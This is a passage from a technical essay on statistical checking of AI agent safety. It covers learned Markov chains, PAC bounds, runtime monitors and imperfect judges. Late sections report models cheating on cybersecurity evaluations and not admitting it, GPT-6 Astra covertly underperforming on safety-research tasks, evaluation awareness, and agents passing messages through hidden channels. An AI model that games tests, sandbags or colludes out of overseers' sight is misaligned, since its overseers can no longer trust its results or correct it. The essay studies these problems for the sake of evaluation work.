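In a chain with these shares as its probabilities, a breach has probability 0.022, equal to the share of recorded runs with a breach (22 in 1,000). *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) proves that this equality holds for the probability that a system fails before it returns to its starting state, and the same reasoning covers complete runs. Each run enters a state as often as it leaves it, except at the start and the end, so the expected number of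 visits to each state in the learned chain equals the average number in the recordings. A run enters u at most once, so the expected number of visits to u is the probability of reaching it.

So if the only question is how often a run ends in a breach, the chain adds nothing to a simple count. It is useful for other questions, such as how high the risk is once a run has reached s1. Developers can also use it to estimate the effect of a change without new runs. For example, if the file store is about to start refusing unchecked releases, they can redirect the transition from u back to s0 and compute the new delivery probability, provided that the agent behaves the same after a refusal.

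We can account for sampling error by giving each transition an interval instead of a single probability. The model is then an interval Markov chain, or an interval MDP if there are still actions to choose. If we divide a permitted error of 5 percent equally among the six transitions, the Clopper-Pearson interval for careless disclosure in s0 is 0.011 to 0.034.

The checker computes an upper bound by value iteration with one change. In each round, for each state, it picks the transition probabilities that make a breach most likely, keeping each within its interval and their total at 1. To do this, it sorts the possible next states by their current values and gives as much probability as it can to those with the highest values. For the lower bound, it gives as much as it can to those with the lowest values.

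For the 1,000 runs above, the chain gives a breach probability between 0.011 and 0.038. The Clopper-Pearson interval computed directly from the same runs is 0.014 to 0.033. The chain's range is wider because all six of its intervals must be correct at once.

### Learning an MDP while choosing the actions

With a fixed agent, one can simply sample complete runs. An unknown MDP is harder, because the developers may want the best or worst probability under any policy, and they cannot sample every policy. Kueffner and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop of three steps:

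1. Sample: run the system, choose actions and count the transitions.
2. Infer: compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, which gives an interval MDP.
3. Solve: compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of interest. If they are too far apart, return to the first step.

The guarantees this loop can provide depend on what the developers know beforehand. In the *white-box* setting, they know all the probabilities and do not need to sample. In the *grey-box* setting, they know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. In the *black-box* setting, they do not know which transitions are possible.

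In the black-box setting, no finite sample can give a guarantee for unlimited horizons without further assumptions. Kueffner and colleagues use the example of a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if not, and no finite series of tails can distinguish the two cases.

A known lower bound on the positive transition probabilities solves this, and also helps decide when an unlimited run may stop. The developers can allot part of their permitted error to finding the possible transitions and then continue as in the grey-box setting.

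Most published versions of the loop also have a statistical flaw. Six of the seven such methods that Kueffner and colleagues survey use the full permitted error in every round and stop once the interval is narrow enough. This is the problem of repeated looks again, and it invalidates the published correctness proofs for those six methods. The seventh divides the permitted error among the rounds, which is valid but needs more samples than necessary.

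The same objection applies to Wang and colleagues' method, which learns the best action in each state without first building an interval MDP. It always tries the action with the highest upper bound, so it takes few samples of actions that cannot affect the result. But it recomputes its intervals after every round with the same permitted error, and stops as soon as they are enough to answer the question.

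Kueffner and colleagues replace these intervals with confidence sequences. Two further changes contribute to the 50-fold average reduction in samples. First, their tool updates the bounds for individual states instead of rebuilding the whole interval MDP, so it can direct new samples to the states where they help most. Second, it can test the value of an action directly, without estimating each transition probability. This helps when an action's possible next states are about equally risky, because how often each one occurs then hardly matters.

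### How errors in the counts affect the result

A small error in a transition probability can cause a large error in the result. Bazille and colleagues show this with a chain that stays in one state for a long time and then moves to one of two final states with equal probability. Suppose each exit has probability 0.001 per step. If the learned chain has 0.0001 for one and 0.0019 for the other, every transition probability is within 0.001 of its true value, but the probability of ending in the first final state is 0.05 instead of 0.5.

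Their main theorem gives a number of visits to each state that prevents this. It uses a quantity B, which measures how strongly the chain can magnify errors. Take the states from which the outcome is still open, find the smallest probability of leaving them within ℓ steps, and divide ℓ by it. The records agent leaves s0 and s1 within two steps with probability at least 0.913, so B is about 2.2. With an error of at most ε and confidence 1 − δ, the required number of visits to state i is

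$$n_i \ge (1.1\,B)^2 \max_j \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}\left[\frac14-\Big(\Big|\frac12-\hat p_{ij}\Big|-\frac23\varepsilon\Big)^2\right].$$

Here p̂<sub>ij</sub> is the observed share of transitions from i to j, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of states with more than one possible successor. For the records agent, an error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence requires about 48,000 visits to s0. Estimating the breach probability directly to the same precision takes at most 9,701 runs.

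The number of visits required depends heavily on the choice of ℓ. Bazille and colleagues define B with the smallest ℓ for which leaving is possible from every open state. For the records agent, that is one step. The only way to leave the two open states in one step from s0 is a breach, which has probability 0.02, so B is 50 and the theorem requires about 25 million visits. Their proof also works with two steps, so this number is much higher than necessary.

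The extra visits allow one chain to cover all formulas in CTL, a temporal logic like PCTL but without probability bounds inside the formula. This includes properties nobody had thought of when the runs were recorded. Bazille and colleagues prove that no learning method can give such a guarantee for all LTL formulas at once. The guarantee also excludes nested PCTL formulas, because when a state's true risk is very close to an inner threshold, a tiny estimation error can change whether the state satisfies the inner formula, which can change the outer probability from 0 to 1.

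The theorem assumes the grey-box setting. It has to avoid estimating a possible transition at zero just because the sample does not contain it, so it uses *Laplace smoothing*, which adds a small number α to every possible transition's count:

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha},$$

where k<sub>i</sub> is the number of possible successors of state i. The value of α has to be small enough for the data to outweigh it. With α = 1 and 30 visits to s0 without a breach, the estimated probability of careless disclosure is 1/33, or 0.030. This figure comes entirely from the smoothing.

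### A monitor for language-model agents

*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) applies this approach to language-model agents as they run. Its monitor looks up the current state in a learned chain and intervenes if the predicted risk is too high. A later version is titled *ProbGuard*.

The first version explains the idea with a household robot that must not run a microwave with a fork inside. Two yes-or-no conditions define the states: whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. This gives four states, plus one for the end of the task. In the learned chain, the probability of eventually reaching the unsafe state is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside. With a limit of 0.05, the monitor does nothing at the start and intervenes when the robot puts the fork in, two steps before the unsafe state. It can stop the robot, ask the user or prompt the language model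 to reconsider.

The probabilities in the chain are less certain than risks given to two decimal places suggest. One transition from the starting state has an estimated probability of 31/184, or 0.17. If that fraction means 31 cases out of 184, its 95 percent interval is about 0.12 to 0.23.

The revised version uses a stove instead. The agent plans to leave the kitchen while the stove is on, and the chain predicts that the agent will stay safe with probability 0.86. This is below the required minimum of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the predicted risk. The agent does not have to act on the warning.

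Wang and Sun tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They recorded 30 runs for each task to learn the chain. The revised results follow.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt if predicted risk exceeds 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halt if it exceeds 0.3 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt if it exceeds 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
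| Halt if it exceeds 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Warn the agent if it exceeds 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest monitor prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but mostly because it halted nearly every run. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed percentages add up to 100, which suggests that every run counted as one or the other. If so, the strictest monitor halted about 87 percent of runs. Halting the same share at random would have left 5.3 percent of all runs unsafe and 7.7 percent completed. The monitor did better than that, but about a fifth of the runs it didn't halt were still unsafe. At a limit of 0.7, the monitor did only slightly better than random halting.

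Warning the agent was more useful, reducing unsafe outcomes by about two-thirds while keeping four-fifths of the completions. The first version also gave figures for AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces explicit rules: 19.79 percent unsafe and 59.38 percent completed. AgentSpec did better on both measures than halting at a predicted risk of 0.5, and it did not reduce completions. The revised results table omits AgentSpec, so it no longer compares the learned chain with simple rules.

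The agent ran at temperature 0, which removes most of its deliberate randomness. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would work for an agent that samples its actions. The chain was learned from runs without warnings, and a warning changes the agent's behaviour, so the chain's predictions no longer strictly apply after the first warning.

Wang and Sun also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At the strictest setting, the monitor warned of a collision or traffic violation up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At the only tested setting without false alarms, the warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the seven scenarios.

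### Does the guarantee hold?

Wang and Sun give a PAC guarantee for the learned chain, based on the theorem of Bazille and colleagues. The first version left out the factor (1.1B)², which is at least 1.21 and often much larger. The revised version includes it but still differs from the original theorem in three ways.

In the main formula, the maximum over successors is inside the squared term instead of in front of the whole expression. This selects the successor that needs the fewest visits, when the theorem requires the one that needs the most. It makes no difference for a state with two successors. For s0 of the records agent, with an error of 0.1, the formula asks for too few visits by a factor of about 1.75. The proof in the appendix has the maximum in the right place. (Bazille and colleagues make the same slip in an intermediate step, but not in the theorem.)

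Wang and Sun also smooth differently. They always use α = 1, whereas Bazille and colleagues adjust α to the data so that smoothing adds at most a tenth of the statistical error. For s0 and an error of 0.1, α = 1 meets that limit only after about 810 visits.

The most important difference is that the guarantee Wang and Sun use for driving covers the risk from the initial state, while a monitor needs the risk from the car's current state. They use Bazille and colleagues' theorem for a single failure property, which needs only 185 to 1,016 runs. The main theorem would require too many runs to collect, because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9 percent of steps, which puts B between 10<sup>7</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup>. Bazille and colleagues note that the key equality between the chain and the recorded runs does not hold in general for states other than the initial one.

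The experiments used far fewer runs than the theorems require. For household tasks, Wang and Sun calculate that a guarantee with an error of 0.1 needs between 530 and 100,000 runs per chain, but they used 30. They acknowledge this and present the experiments as a test of usefulness. Thirty runs without a failure would by themselves rule out only failure rates above about 0.095.

### Who chooses the states

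Wang and Sun derive the states from the safety rule. If the rule mentions the stove, the kitchen and the time away, these three conditions define the states. This keeps the chain small, but a condition the rule omits may still affect what the agent does next.

In *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), the developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file. The software updates an MDP while the agent works and regularly passes it to Storm. The paper's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. Its states are stages such as "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug", and its actions are its 14 tools. In the learned model, for instance, the agent might search the code with probability 0.75 after forming a hypothesis and look for similar function calls with probability 0.25. *AgentGuard* is a proof of concept, and the paper does not report how accurate its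 predictions are.

Another problem is that Koohestani's main query predicts whether the agent will fix the bug from the maximum probability of success over all policies, which can exceed the agent's own probability of success. Suppose the agent chooses a code search 75% of the time and a look at similar calls 25% of the time, and these lead to a fix with probability 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The maximum is 0.8, but the agent's own probability is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. To predict what the agent will do, the software should use the observed action frequencies as the policy and check the induced chain.

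Koohestani names the hand-made states as a limitation. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deriving the abstraction from recorded runs. The name refers to *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), an established model-checking technique that starts with a few coarse states and, whenever the coarse model allows a failure that the real system cannot produce, splits the states responsible. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to propose the abstraction and then learns a probabilistic automaton from the abstracted runs. Both approaches save manual work, but an automatically chosen abstraction can still leave out something that matters.

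### What happens when two situations share a state

Under the Markov assumption, the next state depends only on the current one. An abstraction breaks this assumption if it merges situations in which the agent behaves differently.

Suppose another version of the records agent drafts a reply to every request. In 20 percent of runs, it first reads a sealed file. It later sends the reply to an outside address with probability 0.20 if it has read the file and 0.01 otherwise. The office requires that in at most 3 percent of runs the agent reads a sealed file and then sends a reply outside. The true figure is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 percent, so the agent violates the requirement.

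Now suppose the abstraction has the states "start", "read", "draft", "sent" and "closed". The state "draft" does not record whether the agent has read the file. Across all runs, the agent sends a reply outside after 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 4.8 percent of drafts, so the learned chain uses a probability of 0.048 in both cases.

| Question | True probability | Learned chain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent send a reply outside? | 0.048 | 0.048 |
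| Does it read the sealed file and later send a reply outside? | 0.040 | 0.0096 |
| Once it has read the file, will it send a reply outside? | 0.20 | 0.048 |

An agent that breaks the rule passes the check on the chain. More data does not help, because the estimate converges to 0.0096 and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. A monitor that intervenes when the estimated risk exceeds 0.1 would never intervene, although the real risk after reading the file is 0.2. With other numbers, the chain could overestimate the risk and cause false alarms.

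The fork example may have a similar problem. If the recorded runs came from several instructions, the risk of 0.34 is an average over those instructions. A robot told to heat the fork is much more likely to switch the microwave on than one told to store it there, but the model puts both in the same state.

The remedy is to split "draft" into two states, one for each history, before counting transitions. If a memory of past events is added only after the chain is learned, as when checking an LTL formula, the chain records whether the agent has read the file but still uses 0.048 for both histories. Wang and Sun's method for traffic rules with deadlines has this weakness. It attaches a countdown to the chain after learning it, so the chance that the car stops in the next step cannot depend on how long it has already waited.

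Splitting every state by its full history would satisfy the Markov assumption, but then hardly any state would occur twice. Each additional yes-or-no condition can double the number of states, and 30 runs spread over 32 states leave few visits to each. Developers therefore have to find the few facts about the past that affect what happens next.

### Checking the learned chain against runs

Wang and Sun name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results and state that the PAC guarantee does not cover a bad abstraction. Developers can test for a bad abstraction, preferably on *held-out runs*, which they did not use to choose the states or count transitions. If they keep splitting states until the chain fits the original runs, a good fit on those runs is only weak evidence that the abstraction is good.

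Comparing the predicted overall failure rate with the observed one cannot reveal the problem, because the learned chain reproduces the overall rate whatever the abstraction. In the example, both rates are 0.048. Comparing the rates separately for each state is more informative. Among 2,000 held-out runs, the agent would read the sealed file in about 400 and then send a reply outside in about 80 of those. The observed risk after "read" would be 20 percent, while the chain predicts 4.8 percent.

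Even this can miss an error in the merged state itself, because the prediction of 4.8 percent for "draft" is correct on average. To find the error, developers have to group the visits to "draft" by what happened before and compare what happens next. They can start with the previous state and then try older events, the type of instruction or the number of steps so far. No list of such tests is complete, since the relevant difference may be something nobody recorded.

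These tests also need enough runs. In 30 runs, the agent would read the sealed file about six times. The chance that it sends no reply outside after any of six readings is 26 percent, so the developers could easily miss the problem.

The strongest check of a particular requirement is to evaluate it directly on complete runs, which needs no abstraction beyond the ability to recognise a violation. In the example, about 80 of the 2,000 runs break the rule, and the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.032 to 0.050 lies above the limit of 0.03. If this direct interval and the chain's interval do not overlap, the chain is almost certainly wrong for that requirement.

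There is still little evidence about how well any of these methods work for language-model agents. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. They found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. Monitoring while the agent runs was the most mature approach, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, because each rested on one or two studies in narrow domains.

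One study in the review tested agents that carry out transactions through tools. A monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A Markov chain learned from runs without the monitor might contain few or none of these routes, so its predictions would have to be checked again on runs with the monitor on.

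## Sampling whole runs of language-model agents

Developers can evaluate a requirement directly on complete runs without a state abstraction or the agent's action probabilities. This is often the only method available for a language-model agent with open-ended tasks. However, the interval formulas assume that the runs are independent and marked correctly. Both assumptions are harder to satisfy for these agents than for the simulated systems the method comes from.

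### A procedure for a black-box agent

1. Fix the agent: the model version, the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings such as temperature, and the software that connects them.
2. Define the population of tasks that the requirement covers, and draw tasks from it at random.
3. Reset the environment before each run, including files, databases and any memory the agent keeps.
4. Record everything the agent reads, writes and does, up to a fixed limit on steps or time.
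5. Judge each record against the property and mark it 1 or 0.
6. Analyse the marks with a method that takes account of which runs share a task.

Statistical model checkers already work in much this way. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) connected one to a simulation of how neighbourhoods segregate, in which one of about 320 residents used a language model to decide which neighbours resembled it. The checker only needed the simulation to reset, advance by one step, and return the value of a chosen observation.

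In their preliminary tests, the two smallest models sometimes got stuck while producing tool calls. Developers should decide in advance how to mark runs that never finish, because dropping them would leave an estimated rate for only the runs that finish, which may be the easy ones.

The language model also slowed the simulation. Twenty simulations took 8,917 seconds with it and about 2 seconds without it. At that pace, the records agent's fixed plan of 780 runs would take four days. Blando and colleagues found no effect of the language model on the share of satisfied residents, but this is weak evidence because one resident in 320 directly changes that share by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the confidence intervals could be up to 10 points wide.

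### An average can hide a task that always fails

An agent may usually succeed at one task and almost never at another. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore give each task i its own probability p<sub>i</sub> of the outcome. If we draw a task at random and run the agent on it once, the probability of the outcome is the average of the p<sub>i</sub>, weighted by how often each task comes up.

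Suppose the office receives 50 equally common kinds of request. For one kind, the agent always discloses the file without a check, and for the other 49 it never does. The average breach probability is 0.02, so the agent meets P≤0.03 [F breach] even though every request of that one kind leads to a breach.

PCTL can express the difference if the model starts in a state where the environment draws the task. In that state, P≤0.03 [F breach] limits the average. A nested formula limits the share of bad tasks:

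P≥0.99 [X P≤0.03 [F breach]]

The draw must have a probability of at least 0.99 of producing a task whose breach probability is at most 0.03. The agent in the example fails because 2 percent of its tasks have a breach probability above 0.03.

This stricter requirement takes far more runs to check. To rule out a breach probability of 0.03 or more for every one of the 50 tasks at once, with 95 percent confidence, developers have to divide the permitted error among the tasks. Each task then needs 227 clean runs instead of 99, or 11,350 in total. If the 50 tasks are a random sample from a larger population, then even developers who knew that all 50 were good could rule out only a share of bad tasks above 5.8 percent in that population, at the same confidence. They would need 299 good tasks to rule out a share above 1 percent.

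Milletarì and Kundu give a real example from Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks for agents. They compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training with reinforcement learning. After training, its average success rate on the 98 retail tasks was 0.68, but on 10 of them it never succeeded, before or after training. Some of these 10 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. If each task were run 20 times, for instance, zero successes would rule out only success probabilities above about 0.14.

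### How much repeated runs are worth

Repeating a task shows how the agent varies on that task, but says little about other tasks. With M randomly drawn tasks and m runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{Mm},$$

where τ² is the variance of the p<sub>i</sub> between tasks. More runs per task reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged.

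The formula becomes easier to use with the correlation ρ = τ²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the average over the population. This is the correlation between the marks of two runs on the same randomly drawn task. It is 0 if all tasks are equally risky, and 1 if each task either always or never leads to a breach. The variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{Mm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

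The fraction is the variance for Mm independent runs. The bracket, called the *design effect*, is the factor by which repeating tasks increases that variance. With 50 tasks, 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 runs give an estimate only as precise as about 149 independent runs would.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Design effect | Worth in independent runs |
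|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 149 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 60.7 | 165 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

With 50 tasks, no number of repetitions is worth more than 50/0.3, or 167 independent runs.

An agent that rarely fails can still have a correlation of 0.3. For example, an agent that breaches in 32 percent of runs on 7 percent of the tasks, and never on the rest, has this correlation and an overall breach rate of 2.2 percent. With this correlation, the 95 percent interval for 22 breaches in 1,000 runs is roughly 0.004 to 0.058, compared with 0.014 to 0.033 if the runs were independent.

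Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 runs of each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025. Accounting for the grouping of runs by task raised it to 0.073, so the 400 runs were about as informative as 47 independent ones.

This analysis applies to claims about new tasks. If the office's form allows only 50 kinds of request and developers test all of them, the first term of the variance disappears, and more runs can make the estimate as precise as they like. For a larger population, the simplest sound design is to draw a fresh task for every run, which makes the marks independent, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies. If tasks are repeated, developers must also estimate the correlation, which is unreliable when there are few tasks. They can avoid this by treating each task's average as one observation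 and using Hoeffding's inequality, but with 50 tasks the margin is ±0.19.

Extra runs make an average more precise without changing its expected value, which matters for interpreting the results in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026). The paper's method sends the same prompt to a model many times and counts the failures. Broadwater applied it to four models with 90 prompts from a safety benchmark. With three answers per prompt at temperature 0, two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B, had nearly equal safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5 and 7.8 percent.

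Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides such differences, but the number of answers per prompt cannot alone explain this one. A safe answer scores 1 point, one that does not clearly refuse scores 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one scores 0. Gemma's average score over the 100 answers per prompt is about 0.876. Its average over three answers per prompt should be close to this, and chance is very unlikely to account for a gap of 0.1 across 270 answers. Some other difference between the two evaluations, perhaps in how the answers were scored, must have contributed. Repetition does reveal intermittent failure on a prompt that looked safe in three attempts.

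### Success on every attempt

Many agent studies report *pass^k*, the probability that the agent succeeds on all k independent attempts at the same task. For a task with success probability p, pass^k is p<sup>k</sup>. The records agent delivers with probability 0.9386, so if every request is equally difficult, its pass^8 is 0.9386<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.60.

For a single task, a bound on pass^k is equivalent to a bound on the probability of success. The requirement P≥0.9 [F done] holds exactly when pass^8 is at least 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.43.

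Over several tasks, the average success rate does not determine the average pass^k, because studies compute pass^k for each task and then average. Consider two agents with an average success rate of 0.9. One succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.43. The other always succeeds on nine tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^8 is 0.90. An agent can therefore have a high average pass^k even if it always fails on some tasks. If the average pass^k is A, the average success rate can be anywhere between A and A<sup>1/k</sup>. For example, if the average pass^8 is 0.60, the average success rate is between 0.60 and 0.94.

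The estimate also needs some care. With c successes in n runs of a task, an estimate that is correct on average is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all groups of k recorded runs that contain only successes. For 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 5, this gives 0.553. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 0.590, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

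The similarly named *pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. On Thinkingbox, the additional training raised Qwen's average success on banking tasks from 0.48 to 0.62, but its pass@20 across all tasks hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. For harmful outcomes, pass@k is the relevant measure because it is the chance that someone who makes the same request k times gets at least one breach.

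*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents based on two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with two attempts per configuration. The paper claims that single-attempt success overestimates reliability by 20 to 40 percent, but its results by task type show a smaller gap. The largest drop is from 87.5 percent success on one attempt to 75 percent on both. This is the largest drop possible at that success rate, which implies that no pair of attempts contained two failures. The failures in this small sample therefore look intermittent rather than caused by impossible tasks.

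An agent can be consistent without succeeding. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the largest of these comparisons by number of models, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They score consistency on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate. A task the agent always fails therefore scores 1, as does one it always completes. With only five runs, a task whose true success rate is one half scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

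Rabanser and colleagues found modest consistency even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. They kept safety violations out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. Five runs per task are enough to compare averages over many tasks, but not to show that an agent is safe on any one task, since five runs without a violation rule out only violation probabilities above 0.45 at 95% confidence.

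### When the judge makes mistakes

The analysis counts the judge's reports, which depend first on how failure is defined. Broadwater's two models at temperature 0 show how much the reports depend on that definition.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

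Even with a clear definition, the judge can miss breaches and flag clean runs. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, give a formula for how often an imperfect judge accepts an answer, and the same formula works for breaches. If the judge catches a share s of the breaches and wrongly flags a share f of the clean runs, the reported rate is

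$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If the true breach rate is 2.2 percent, a judge that catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean runs will flag 0.9 × 0.022 + 0.02 × 0.978, or about 3.9 percent, of all runs. The agent therefore appears to violate the 3 percent limit that it meets, and about half of the flagged runs are clean. False alarms distort the measured rate far more than missed breaches do because clean runs are much more common than breaches.

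If s and f are known, developers can solve for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

This recovers the 2.2 percent, but the result is very sensitive to f. A reported rate of 3.9 percent implies a true rate of 3.3 percent if the judge flags 1 percent of clean runs, and 1.1 percent if it flags 3 percent. To measure f to within half a percentage point, someone would have to check about 3,000 clean runs by hand.

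Having a person read the flagged runs usually takes less work. In 1,000 runs of the records agent, the judge flags about 39, and reading those removes the false alarms. About two breaches remain among the 961 unflagged runs. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs helps put an upper bound on this number, but finding no breaches in a sample of 300 only rules out a breach rate above 1 percent among the unflagged runs.

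Another option is to have the same judge vote several times and take the majority. Rautenberg and Schippkus prove that the error of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of votes if each vote is independent and right more often than wrong. With three independent votes, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent would fall to about 0.1 percent. Their experiments confirmed the formulas, but used an artificial judge built to err at random. A language model that misreads a rule will probably misread it again on the next vote, which would keep the error near 2 percent.

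An error in a benchmark's answer key can also cause every run of a task to fail. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. When every run of a task fails, developers should read the task before blaming the agent.

The judge also needs the whole record, not just the final result, because a requirement such as P≤0.03 [F breach] covers every step. A leak counts even if the agent later cleans it up. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Some looked up answers online or attacked systems unrelated to the task. A judge that checked only for the right answer would have passed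 runs in which the model got that answer by cheating.

Asking the agent does not solve this, because the models named their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not a reliable substitute, since some models wrote almost none for the step in question. AISI combines a language-model monitor with manual review.

A judge's accuracy on one agent may not carry over to the next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Developers therefore have to measure s and f again for each new model.

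### Wording, faults and framing

The population of tasks has to include the different ways people phrase them. In Gupta's tests, agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9 percent) with the original instructions, and in 141 of 160 (88.1 percent) with paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that models varied a lot in their sensitivity to paraphrases, although most handled simulated technical faults well.

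Small samples limit what such comparisons can show. Gupta ranks rate limits, which temporarily block an agent from using a tool, as the most damaging type of fault. The agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and in 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults, a difference too small to support that ranking.

Framing can change behaviour even when the technical work is the same. In November 2026, OpenAI reported on paired coding tasks framed as either safety research or research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety framing and 16 percent under the capabilities framing. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes these figures from OpenAI's post.

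*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how OpenAI built the pairs by changing only names, comments and documentation in otherwise identical code. When the researchers excluded open refusals, a gap of 5 points remained. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when they excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. That result fits OpenAI's suggestion that the model was too cautious but does not prove it, because excluding runs by what happened during them can also remove other differences.

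These percentages are shares of graded items, not probabilities that a run succeeds, but they show that two tasks with the same technical content can have different outcome distributions. A test suite written in neutral language could therefore give a precise estimate for a framing that the agent's users rarely use.

### Does the agent behave the same outside the test?

An agent may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, than GPT-6 Astra.

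An agent might treat every task the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and then the measured breach rate would still apply in deployment. Developers can look for a difference by comparing runs with and without a stated suspicion, but if the agent nearly always states one, few runs are left for comparison. If 950 of 1,000 runs contained a stated suspicion, the other 50 could rule out only breach rates above about 6 percent, even if none of them contained a breach. The two groups may also contain different tasks, and an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

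Running more tests narrows the interval around the breach rate under test conditions, but neither the extra runs nor any statistical formula limits how far that rate is from the breach rate in deployment.

The most direct remedy is to sample from deployment. The office could let the records agent handle a random sample of real requests while a person approves each release, so that an attempted breach is recorded but causes no harm. The requests would have the right mix and wording, and each would be run only once, so the analysis would not have to correct for repeated tasks. The agent must not be able to see the approval step, or it could again behave as if in a test. Replaying old requests in a copy of the environment allows repeated runs, but the agent may notice the copy.

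A weakness of deployment data is that nobody has set up the tasks with known correct results. OpenAI searched records of its staff's everyday use of Codex, its coding agent. IT之家 reports that in 0.25 percent of safety-related tasks and 0.11 percent of ordinary capabilities research tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to help less without saying so. These rates probably underestimate covert underperformance, because the reasoning showed no obvious decision of this kind in most of the sessions that first made researchers suspicious. In terms of the judge formula, s was small and its value was unknown.

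### Agents that affect one another

Agents that share an environment can influence each other's runs. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which agents left each other messages in an internal database. After researchers removed that channel, the agents reportedly found another.

This affects both the estimate and its margin of error. Suppose an agent cheats 2 percent of the time when tested alone, but 40 percent of the time when a neighbouring agent cheats. If half of the deployed agents have a cheating neighbour and the rest behave as they do alone, 21 percent of them cheat. Runs are also correlated within each group, so the design effect applies with groups in place of tasks. If there are 50 separate groups of 20 agents and the correlation within each group is 0.3, the 1,000 runs again give about as much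 precision as 149 independent runs.

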